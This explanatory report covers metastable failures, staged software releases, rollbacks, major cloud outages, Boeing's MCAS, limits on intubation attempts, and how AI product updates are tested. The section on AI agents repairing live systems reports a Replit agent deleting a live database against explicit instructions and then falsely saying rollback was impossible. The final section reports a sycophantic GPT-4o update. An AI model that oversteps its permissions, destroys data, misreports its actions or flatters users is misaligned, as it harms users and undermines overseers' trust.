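Engineers call this kind of trap a metastable failure. A temporary event, called the trigger, overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), by Nathan Bronson and colleagues, grouped several familiar kinds of outage under this name.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally gets 700. Another program on the same machines cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, each client sends its request again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the other program finishes, capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests a second are still arriving, so requests keep timing out and clients keep repeating them.

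To break this loop, engineers must cut new requests below 500 a second, since 500 doubled is 1,000. A service that normally gets fewer than 500 would recover by itself. One that gets between 500 and 1,000 works well on ordinary days but is vulnerable to a trigger. Firms run their systems in this range because it is much cheaper. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache (a store of recent answers) answers 90 percent of them. If the cache fails, the database gets ten times what it can handle.

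Small differences in conditions can determine whether a system slows down briefly or suffers a lasting outage. Huang and colleagues cut most of a test database's processing power for ten seconds. Clients' retries roughly tripled the traffic, useful work fell by about 90 percent, and the database did not recover after the cut ended. It did recover when the cut lasted nine seconds, and also when the cut lasted ten seconds but normal traffic was about 30 percent lower.

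They also searched hundreds of public incident reports and listed 21 outages that were, or plausibly could have been, metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs. Outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least 4 of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages in a decade were metastable failures. These figures cover only outages serious enough for a public report, and the researchers had to judge from incomplete accounts whether a feedback loop was at work, so we can't use the figures to estimate how common such failures are overall.

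Some repairs made later failures worse. After an outage at Spotify, engineers added detailed logging to the error-handling code to understand the retries better. In the next outage, writing the logs added work to each retry, which worsened the overload. After Amazon's SimpleDB database failed in 2014, its engineers decided that servers had stopped retrying too soon and should keep going. But unlimited retries add load to an overloaded system, which causes more failures and more retries. About a year later, servers that kept retrying helped to bring down another Amazon database.

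A canary may not reveal the danger, because the loop may start only under heavy load. In one Microsoft case, engineers rushed out inefficient code just before a holiday weekend, and the service failed when normal traffic returned. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using mathematical models and simulations to predict which conditions make a service vulnerable.

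### Restarting in stages after Amazon's 2025 outage

Amazon's outage of October 2025 began with a check that had gone out of date. Several copies of a program update the network addresses that other computers use to find DynamoDB, a database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* explains that before applying a new plan for these addresses, each copy checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, one copy passed this check, then ran into long delays and had to retry several addresses. Meanwhile a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting very old ones.

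The first copy then overwrote the new plan with its own old plan because it didn't repeat the check. The second copy's clean-up deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB in northern Virginia with no addresses. The automatic system couldn't repair the damage, so people had to restore the addresses. They finished by 2:25 in the morning, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

The original fault was now fixed, but customers still couldn't start new virtual servers. Amazon's management software has to hold a current lease on a physical machine before it can start anything there, and many leases had expired during the outage. The software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and it made no progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure.

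Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 its engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting selected machines that ran the management software, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the leases were back and some new servers were starting, but they had to wait for network connections because a backlog had built up there too. That backlog cleared at 10:36.

Meanwhile, another check caused more trouble. Amazon's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, remove any server that fails a health check. They tested new servers before the network connections were ready, so healthy equipment repeatedly failed the check, left service and came back. These repeated changes slowed the checking system, and it began to remove larger blocks of equipment. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal.

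From 11:23 they gradually relaxed the limits on requests, and new servers were starting normally by 1:50 in the afternoon, more than 11 hours after the original fault was fixed. Removing the limits as soon as the leases were back could have let all the waiting customers overload the network software again. Google recommends a similar order for any service that keeps crashing under load. Engineers fix the trigger, cut traffic sharply (to perhaps 1 percent), wait until most servers are healthy, and then let traffic back in gradually. Google also recommends trying a restart on a few servers first, since servers with empty caches work more slowly and may make the overload worse.

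We don't know how much of the delay was unavoidable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* points out that Amazon's summary doesn't explain why recovery took so long. Amazon switched off the faulty address program worldwide until it could fix the fault, and said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks.

### How many attempts a patient can bear

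A failed request usually has no lasting effect on a server, but a patient's throat may swell or bleed after a failed attempt to insert a breathing tube. Anaesthetists often insert this tube into the windpipe, which is called intubation, because an anaesthetised patient may not be able to breathe unaided. Each failed attempt can make the next one harder and takes time, during which the patient may be getting no oxygen.

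In its 2015 guideline, the Difficult Airway Society, a British medical body, allowed at most three attempts at intubation (putting a breathing tube into the windpipe), plus a fourth by a more experienced colleague. Anaesthetists should change something before each new attempt, such as the instrument or the position of the patient's head. If intubation fails, they should say so aloud and move to the next plan, which is to place a different device above the windpipe. If that delivers oxygen, the team should stop and think, and waking the patient may be the best option. If it doesn't, they try a face mask, and if that fails too, they cut an opening in the front of the neck.

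The society's 2025 revision also limits attempts and puts more emphasis on making the first one succeed, for example by using an instrument with a camera. The fixed limit helps because people under pressure tend to keep trying something that nearly worked. It also gives nurses and junior doctors an agreed point at which to speak up.

The best-known figures on repeated attempts come from Thomas Mort (2004), who studied records of 2,833 emergency intubations of critically ill patients outside the operating theatre.

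| Complication | One or two attempts | Three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 11.8% | 70% |
| Stomach contents in the airway or lungs | 0.8% | 13% |
| Very slow heartbeat | 1.6% | 21% |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.7% | 11% |

These differences are huge, but the third attempt may not have caused them. Mort didn't assign patients to a number of attempts, and those who needed three or more probably had more difficult airways and may have been sicker. A complication can also lead to extra attempts, since an anaesthetist can't see well when stomach contents fill the throat. We therefore can't work out from these figures how many cardiac arrests a limit of two attempts would prevent. But patients who reach a third attempt are in great danger, so the next plan should already be ready.

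### A system that kept trying on bad information

MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, repeated its action without taking the pilots' response into account. It used only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the nose's angle to the oncoming air. When that sensor showed the angle was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS acted again.

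On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the plane dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The pilots cut electric power to the tail control, but at that speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel far enough. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

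MCAS could move the tail by at most 2.5 degrees at a time, but there was no effective limit on the total. If MCAS moves the tail by 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by 2, the tail is half a degree further out of position after each round. Boeing had also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and correct it quickly. Investigators found that Boeing hadn't properly considered how many other alarms a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

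The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared a redesigned version in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, and if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees it stays off for the rest of the flight. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't act again until the sensors have returned to normal. It also can't move the tail too far for pilots to control the plane by pulling back on the column. A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the pilots decide what to do.

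### A rollback that spread the fault

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made a faulty software installation worse by trying to undo it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an order of October 2013. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician had missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using years before. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

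Power Peg split a large order into small ones and sent them until it had filled the large order. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares already traded, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders with the flag reached the eighth server. Power Peg began sending small orders and did not stop when the large orders were filled, because it could not detect that the small ones had succeeded.

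Knight's staff saw that something was wrong but didn't know the cause. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also still had Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag, so all eight servers now had the fault. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than 460 million dollars.

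Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. A rival bought the firm in July 2013, and the SEC imposed a $12 million penalty that October.

The old code had been harmless in July because nobody was sending it flagged orders. A rollback restores the old software, but the conditions it runs in may have changed, so the rollback is a new change that needs its own checks. Engineers should confirm that the old version can handle the current inputs and stored data, try it on one server if time allows, and check the result. If Knight had removed the new code from one server and watched its orders for a minute, the fault would probably have been obvious.

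When nobody understands the fault, stopping the system is often safer than undoing the change. Switching off all eight servers would have ended Knight's runaway orders whatever their cause, although its customers would have had to trade elsewhere that morning. But pilots and anaesthetists may have no safe way to stop everything, so they need a fallback prepared in advance.

### AI agents that repair live systems

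Software firms have begun to use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, to diagnose and repair faults. An agent can try ten repairs before an engineer has read the first error message. If each repair changes the system slightly, the eleventh attempt starts from a state nobody planned.

STRATUS, a system that Yinfang Chen and colleagues described in 2025, undoes each failed repair before trying another. Separate agents detect a fault, find its likely cause and attempt a repair. Before a repair, the system records its starting point and measures how serious the fault is, for example by counting active alerts. The repair agent may take only a limited number of steps, all of which the system must know how to reverse. If things are worse afterwards, an undo agent undoes the steps in reverse order, and the repair agent uses what it has learned to try something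 else.

Chen and colleagues call this guarantee transactional no-regression, meaning that a failed repair never leaves the system worse than it was at the start. It depends on the assumptions that nobody else changes the system at the same time, that the undo faithfully restores the earlier state, and that the number of steps before a check stays small. STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier agents on two collections of simulated cloud faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench.

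That is a good result, but it comes from test systems, which have no customers. On a live system, a bad repair may harm people before it is undone, and the alert count misses any harm that no alert covers. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on large computer systems, compares the STRATUS guarantee to a rollback mechanism. It found that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code collections and test systems, with only one study of agent applications in real use.

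In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

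The agent wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and panicked. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a language model can produce a plausible account of its actions without any access to their causes. But Lemkin's instruction clearly wasn't enough, because the agent still had permission to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on new code would not be working on real records.

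The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system the previous December. The agent reportedly chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and a tool that customers use to track their spending was unavailable for 13 hours. Amazon said the cause was an engineer's access settings, which were too broad, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. Both accounts may be right, since broad permissions are more dangerous when the agent using them may decide that the quickest repair is to delete everything and start again.

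If the parcel company lets an agent repair its refund system, it can prevent the agent from deleting anything, limit how many repairs the agent may try, and call an engineer when the agent reaches that limit. The company should also check the outcome of each repair in the payment firm's records, because the agent may report that a refund failed when the customer has already received it.

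## How are software changes staged, and why do staged releases still fail?

Large software firms send each change through a pipeline, an automated series of tests and stages between the engineer and the customers. The pipeline moves a change forward if the measurements look normal and undoes it if they don't. This catches many faults, but some of the largest recent outages happened at firms with good pipelines. The harmful change sometimes skipped the stages and sometimes passed through them before anything triggered the fault.

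### One change on its way to every customer

When an engineer at Amazon's cloud division finishes some code, a colleague reviews it and considers whether Amazon could roll the change back safely. Nobody else has to approve it after that. Clare Liguori, in the article that Amazon Web Services reprinted, writes that she usually then forgets about her change and starts her next task.

The pipeline tests the code and installs it in several test environments. Amazon makes the last one as much like the real service as it can, with the same alarms. One machine there runs the new code beside the old for perhaps half an hour or an hour, which can reveal conflicts between the two versions.

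In Amazon's account, changes go straight from these tests to real customers, but some firms add a shadow run. WarpStream, which makes data-streaming software, first installs each new version of its control software in a shadow service. Engineers get an alert if the shadow service's answers differ from the real ones. They can list the differences they expect, so that only unexpected ones trigger an alert.

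When Liguori wrote the article in 2020, Amazon had 24 regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. Regions contain several zones, and the pipeline never updates two zones in the same region at once. It releases a change in waves, and each wave starts on one machine or a similarly small unit in each place. A typical service might use these waves:

| Wave | Where the new code goes | Minimum wait after the wave |
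|---|---|---|
| 1 | One region with few requests | 12 hours |
| 2 | One busy region | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | The remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

The pipeline also waits at least an hour after the one-machine stage of each wave. The minimum waits total 25 to 33 hours. The rest of the usual four or five business days includes further waits within each wave, installation, and hours when releases are not allowed to start. The longest wait comes early, when engineers know least about the change.

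Waiting for a fixed time isn't enough, because a service might get hardly any requests overnight. The pipeline can therefore also wait for a set amount of use, such as 100 requests of a particular kind. The new code has then probably run, but by the rule of three, 100 requests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent.

After the one-machine stage, the pipeline usually replaces at most a third of a region's machines at a time, so the others can carry the load. Some teams replace only 5 percent at a time but roll back a third at a time if something goes wrong.

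Normally nobody watches a release. If errors or delays rise too far, an alarm calls an engineer and starts a rollback, which is often under way before the engineer has looked at the problem. A fault on one machine might barely affect the figures for a whole region, so the machine has its own alarms. An alarm on any of a team's services in a region rolls back all the team's current releases there. This sometimes undoes a harmless change, but the team can release it again later.

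The pipeline won't start a new stage while an alarm is active, unless an engineer overrides the block to release a fix. It also doesn't start new stages at night, on weekends or on holidays, when engineers take longer to respond, and many teams exclude Fridays too. These closed periods can't be too long, because changes pile up and then go out together, which makes a fault in the batch more likely.

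### Feature flags

AWS describes feature flags as settings that turn parts of a program on or off. A firm can install new code everywhere with the feature switched off, then turn it on for its own staff, then for 1 percent of customers, then for more. If something goes wrong, engineers can turn the feature off without reinstalling the old code.

For example, if the parcel company wants its assistant to issue refunds of up to 200 dollars, it can install the code this week and turn on the larger refunds for only a few customers next week. It can then check separately whether the installation broke anything and whether the larger refunds cause problems.

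A flag change can reach every customer in seconds, which is useful in an emergency but dangerous when the setting is wrong. Amazon therefore sends flag changes through the same stages as code, with the same automatic rollback. Engineers also have to remove flags that are no longer needed. Knight Capital's losses began when its engineers reused an old flag that could still switch on forgotten code.

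### How Google judges a canary

Suppose 2 percent of the assistant's conversations failed last week, and 2 percent fail this week on a canary running a new version. This week is quiet, with few difficult cases, and the old version is failing in only 1 percent of conversations. The new version is therefore failing twice as often as the old one, but the company can see this only by comparing the canary with this week's control.

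*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated this comparison with a system that was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A release tool installs a change on some machines, then specifies which machines have it, which to use as a control, and what period to compare. The service needs at least five minutes of data. For each measure, such as the crash rate, it runs a statistical test comparing the two groups and returns a pass or a fail.

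One failed check normally fails the whole change. With dozens of checks, that rule would stop many harmless changes, so the service also considers how similar changes have done on each check. Suppose a check has passed in 30 of the last 50 releases of a program, and the service expects a pass only when the past rate is above 90 percent. It then expects this check to fail and ignores the failure. If the check had passed 49 times out of 50, a failure would count. (The real system gives more weight to recent and similar releases.)

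The release tool gets back PASS or FAIL, or NONE if the service couldn't reach a verdict. Davidovič and Beyer left out any measure of confidence because each tool would then have needed its own rule for acting on it.

Repeated retries can lead the service to accept a fault. Suppose a check has passed 49 times out of 50, and an engineer then releases a bad version and keeps retrying after each FAIL. After five more failures, the pass rate has fallen to 89 percent, so the service treats failure as normal for that check and ignores it on the sixth attempt. Vaughan described the same drift at NASA. Davidovič and Beyer expect the risk to shrink as engineers come to trust the service and investigate a FAIL instead of retrying.

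Some engineers who distrusted the service overrode a FAIL verdict and released a broken version, and incidents followed. The service's mistakes give them some reason for doubt. For example, if a new version is much better but takes twice as long to answer, the service may flag the delay separately in every location. Davidovič and Beyer have tried to earn engineers' trust with plain explanations and graphs of each verdict.

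### How many outages do canaries prevent?

Davidovič and Beyer found it very hard to measure the benefit of preventing outages, because nobody can observe an outage that didn't happen. They considered deliberately ignoring some of the service's FAIL verdicts, but didn't expect a clear result because the severity of an outage depends on so many other things. Instead, they looked at major outages that the service could have prevented but didn't, and estimated the value of adding what it would have needed to prevent them.

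"Canary Analysis Service" concludes that the service it describes has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that Google teams that don't use it have noticeably more such outages. The paper gives no figures for that comparison, and teams that adopt canaries may also be more careful in other ways.

Waze, a navigation app that Google owns, estimates that canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. Such estimates usually depend on someone reviewing past incidents and judging which ones a canary would have caught. The reviewer already knows each cause, so they can easily imagine a check for that exact fault. The true share could be much lower, and it could differ greatly at a firm whose outages mostly come from suppliers or power cuts.

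Google Cloud recommends testing a canary system on one version known to be good and another known to be bad, adding a fault on purpose if necessary. If a company plants 50 faults and its canary catches 30, it can estimate the catch rate in the earlier arithmetic at 60 percent. But that estimate covers only the kinds of fault its engineers thought to plant.

### CrowdStrike: a file that skipped the stages

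CrowdStrike, an American security firm, sells the Falcon sensor, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. New versions of its code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The sensor also downloaded small files describing new kinds of attack, which were meant to keep up with attackers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that these files did not go through the same stages, and that CrowdStrike relied on an automatic check before releasing them.

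On 19 July 2024, a new file required the sensor to examine a 21st piece of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The outage affected millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

The mismatch had been in the sensor since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that four earlier files had worked without trouble because they accepted any value in the 21st place, so the sensor never had to look for one. The tests also accepted any value there, and the automatic check was built on the wrong assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

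CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Staff had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. A small canary would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because computers crashed soon after they received the file. Sending the file to 1 percent of computers an hour before the rest would have left the others without the new attack description for that hour, but spared them the crash.

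CrowdStrike now sends these files to a canary first and then to larger and larger groups, with soak time after each. Customers can also choose when and where to accept them. CrowdStrike published both documents within weeks of the outage, so they can't show whether it has kept following the rule. A period without failures since then would be limited evidence, because the faulty sensor had also handled four earlier additions without trouble.

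### Google Cloud: stages that never ran the new code

A staged release can miss a fault if the faulty code doesn't run during the release. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to its cloud services are allowed. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Google's explanation that the code went out region by region, but that the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change. No such change happened during the release, so every region passed without running the faulty code.

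At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields was added. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds because limits on customers' use have to apply everywhere. Service Control couldn't handle the blank fields and crashed repeatedly in every region.

Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten, according to BTW Media. Cyber Security News reports that they had deployed a switch to bypass the faulty check within 40 minutes. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), which repeats Google's first statement, reports that most regions recovered in about two hours. In the us-central1 region, the database that held the policies became overloaded, and the incident lasted three hours in all.

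Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's view that the fault would have been found in staging if the feature had been behind a flag. That seems overstated. A flag would have let Google turn the feature on one region at a time, but the fault would have stayed hidden unless a policy with blank fields arrived before the feature was on everywhere. A flag would also have made the feature quicker to switch off.

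Google promised to spread such data gradually, leaving time to notice problems, and to put changes to critical programs behind flags that start switched off. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this has worked. If Google now stops a bad policy in the first region, customers elsewhere may never hear of it, and a later outage with another cause, such as a power failure, doesn't show whether these measures work.

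### Cloudflare: a fault that came and went

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, to speed up pages and block attacks. Part of it decides whether a visitor is a person or a program, using a file of traits that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes and sends to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind this file. The change caused duplicate entries that pushed the file over a fixed limit of 200 traits, and the software that read it failed.

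The engineers had applied the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to recognise. A rebuild produced a bad file only if it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. If a fifth of the database had them, for example, about one file in five would have been bad. Each bad file still went to every machine, so staging the database change did not limit the fault to a fraction of customers.

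The network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again. Cloudflare (2025) says its engineers suspected an attack, partly because of this pattern and partly because the company's status page, which another firm hosts, happened to go down too. Eventually every rebuild produced a bad file and the network stayed down.

An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline. The engineers didn't identify the file as the cause until 13:37. They stopped the system from making new files at 14:24 and had sent out an old one by 14:30. Automatic rollback like Amazon's might not have helped, because it undoes a team's own releases, and here a database change broke a different part of the network.

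A second outage followed on 5 December, when Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly announced flaw in widely used web software. One of its changes stopped some customers' sites from working. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage affected about 28 percent of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare released the change through a system of flags that reached the whole network at once.

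The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that worldwide configuration errors often cause large outages. We would expect this if staging works, because when pipelines catch most faulty code early, a larger share of the remaining large outages will come from changes that don't go through a pipeline.

Cloudflare then began a programme called Code Orange: Fail Small, which InfoQ (2026) describes as a plan to release settings in phases, like software. By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built a tool that does this, with health checks and automatic rollback, and said its internal settings "in most cases" no longer reach the network instantly. If the network gets a file it can't read, it should now keep using the last good one. Cloudflare says these changes would have stopped the November fault after it affected only a small percentage of traffic.

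### Cloudflare again: slow steps without a gate

Before the programme was finished, a change made under it caused another outage. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own ranges of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the internet so that traffic can reach them. Cloudflare staff used to remove ranges by hand when customers asked, which was risky, so engineers wrote software to do it.

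The program was supposed to request only the ranges awaiting deletion, but it left the value in that request blank, and the system returned every range (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The program then began to delete them all, along with the settings attached to them. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a range, but not what would happen when a program made the changes on its own.

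The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges in 50 minutes, or roughly 22 a minute, before an engineer found it and shut it down. At that rate it would have withdrawn all of them in about three and a quarter hours. The slow pace limited the damage, but the program had no step where it would stop and check that the customers it had just changed were still online. A limit of ten deletions an hour without approval would have stopped it within a minute.

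Cloudflare plans to add such a limit, which will halt changes that are too fast or too broad. It also plans to save copies of customers' settings and release them in stages, so that engineers can quickly return to a version that worked. The system involved in the February outage didn't have staged settings yet, so the outage doesn't show that staging failed. But it shows that the changes made under a safety programme can also go wrong. When Cloudflare announced that the programme was complete, it said the work would have prevented the November and December outages, and didn't mention February's.

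| Outage | Exposure | Time to detect | Time to withdraw the change | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Millions of Windows computers | At most 78 minutes | 78 minutes | About 11 days for 99% |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Cloud customers worldwide | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Most of its main traffic | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 5 hours 40 minutes |
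| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A quarter of customers' own address ranges | 17 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours |

(For Google, the time to withdraw the change is the time taken to bypass the faulty check. Tuber and Trumic give a total of just over six hours for the February outage, but the times in their own timeline are just over five hours apart.)

### Changes that cannot simply be undone

In all four outages, the damage outlasted the faulty change. How long it lasted depended partly on what the change had destroyed. In February, many Cloudflare customers could get back online by pressing a switch, because they had lost only the announcement of their addresses. About 300 address ranges had also lost their settings, which engineers had to restore and send to every machine on the network.

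Engineers can often split an irreversible change into several reversible steps and a small final step that can't be undone. To delete data, for example, a company can first mark the records as deleted and hide them from its programs without erasing them. If a customer complains or a program stops working, the company can restore the records by removing the mark. After a set period, such as 30 days, a separate program permanently erases them a few at a time. Cloudflare's system had a list of ranges awaiting deletion, but the faulty request never used it. The program that erases records should therefore check the mark on each record itself, and stop if the number of records to erase is much larger than usual.

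A change of format needs a different split. Suppose the parcel company stores each address as one line of text and wants to store the postcode separately. Since the original code can't read the new format, the company changes the code that reads addresses before the code that writes them:

| Step | What the company does | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installs code that reads both formats but still writes the old one | Yes, to the original code |
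| 2 | Starts writing new addresses in the new format | Yes, to the code from step 1 |
| 3 | Converts the old addresses and keeps copies of them | Yes, while it has the copies |
| 4 | Deletes the copies and the code that reads the old format | No |

The soak time before step 2 matters most, because after that step the company can't safely return to the original code. By then, step 1 has to be on every machine and have run long enough to show any faults it has. Step 4 can wait for months, since it only saves space and tidies the code.

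Copies can't help with messages, because the company can't take back an email once a customer has read it. But it can do most of the work before sending any. Suppose the assistant is due to offer refunds to 40,000 customers whose parcels were late. The company can have it write all the emails without sending them, then count them, add up the money they promise and have staff read 100. It can then send 400 and wait a day for replies.

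If the amounts are wrong, the company still has to honour or correct 400 promises, and each correction is another message it can't take back. The other 39,600 emails are still in the queue, where staff can change or delete them.

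## How are updates to AI products tested and withdrawn?

The parcel company can change how its assistant behaves for customers without changing the weights of the AI model behind it, which are the numbers learned in training. Suppose an engineer edits the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to tell the assistant to apologise for delays. The next morning, the assistant also apologises to customers whose parcels arrived on time.

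### What counts as a change

At least seven parts of an AI product can affect its answers:

| Part | What it does in the assistant | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Produce the replies | A newer model |
| Prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | A new line about apologies |
| Retrieval data | Supply documents the model looks up | New warranty terms |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier conversations | A new format for the notes |
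| Tools | Let the model act, for example by paying a refund | A higher refund limit |
| Filters | Block some requests or replies | A stricter rule on legal questions |
| Serving software | Runs the model and sends each request to a machine | A new way of sharing traffic |

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* uses a similar list for AI agents and adds to it the logic that decides an agent's next step and the limits on what the agent may do.

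The parts depend on each other. Suppose the company installs a refund tool that expects amounts in cents, and changes the prompt so that the model gives them in cents. If the tool causes trouble and the company restores the old tool, which expects dollars, but keeps the new prompt, a refund of $40 becomes $4,000. With seven parts and two versions of each, there are 128 combinations, and the company may have tested only two of them. It is safer to give the whole combination one version number, record that number with every conversation, and roll everything back together.

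Retrieval data and memory are the hardest parts to roll back. If the warranty terms really changed on Tuesday, Monday's documents are now wrong. If customers have given the assistant new addresses since Monday, restoring Monday's memory loses them. The company therefore needs the old tool versions, flags and routing settings, along with either a snapshot of the memory or a way to reverse changes to it. It should also practise the rollback in advance.

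### From offline tests to full release

An update to an AI product can go through much the same stages as other software, but each stage is harder to judge.

In offline evaluation, engineers give the new version a set of questions and score the answers. Ordinary software should usually give the same output for the same input, so one run of each test is often enough. A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose the old model gets a warranty question right 95 percent of the time and the new one 80 percent. The new model will probably pass if it is asked only once. If the test requires ten correct answers in a row, the new model fails 89 percent of the time, but the old one also fails 40 percent of the time. The company has to ask each model the question many times and compare how often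 they get it right.

Somebody also has to decide which answers are good. A program can check a refund amount, but not whether a reply to an angry customer was tactful. Companies often use another AI model to mark such answers, which is quick, but that model may give higher marks for a certain style than for correctness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's experts also spend time talking to each new model, which staff call "vibe checks", to catch problems that automatic tests miss.

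In a shadow run, engineers have to judge whether the differences between the old and new versions' replies matter, because two good replies to the same customer rarely use the same words. They also have to give the new version simulated tools, or it would pay every refund a second time. Once a simulated tool has confirmed a refund that was never made, the rest of that conversation is based partly on false information.

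In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested staged upgrades on a simulated robot that received new versions of its skills in six rounds. When new versions went straight into use, the robot completed 72.9 percent of its tasks, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60 percent by the last round. With compatibility checks, isolated tests, a shadow run and a gate, it completed 67.4 percent and had no unsafe activations. The isolated tests missed about 40 percent of the regressions, which the shadow runs then revealed. Rollback worked in 79.8 percent of the cases where a skill got worse after activation.

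A canary can limit what an AI product does as well as how many people use it. The company might give 1 percent of customers a new version that can look up parcels but not pay refunds, or one that can call each tool only three times in a conversation. For an agent that changes records, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that a shadow run, or a mode in which a person approves each action, may be more suitable than live use. Rare and slow harms are as hard to detect as in any other canary, and customers may give a thumbs-up to warranty advice that is friendly but wrong.

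The comparison test, or A/B test, randomly gives some customers the old version and others the new one. It is used to find out which is better, whereas a canary is mainly used to detect damage. But customers are used to the old version. They may have learned to type only a parcel number because the old model always guessed what they wanted, so a new model that replies with a question first looks worse for a few weeks. The company can partly correct for this by looking separately at customers who have never used the assistant.

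After full release, people may start using the product for things the tests don't cover. By spring 2025, people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and OpenAI says this use had not been a primary focus of its work.

### The GPT-4o update that pleased its testers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

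OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

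The update did well in most offline evaluations, and the small group of users in the comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, but none of the checks before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results despite its testers' vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

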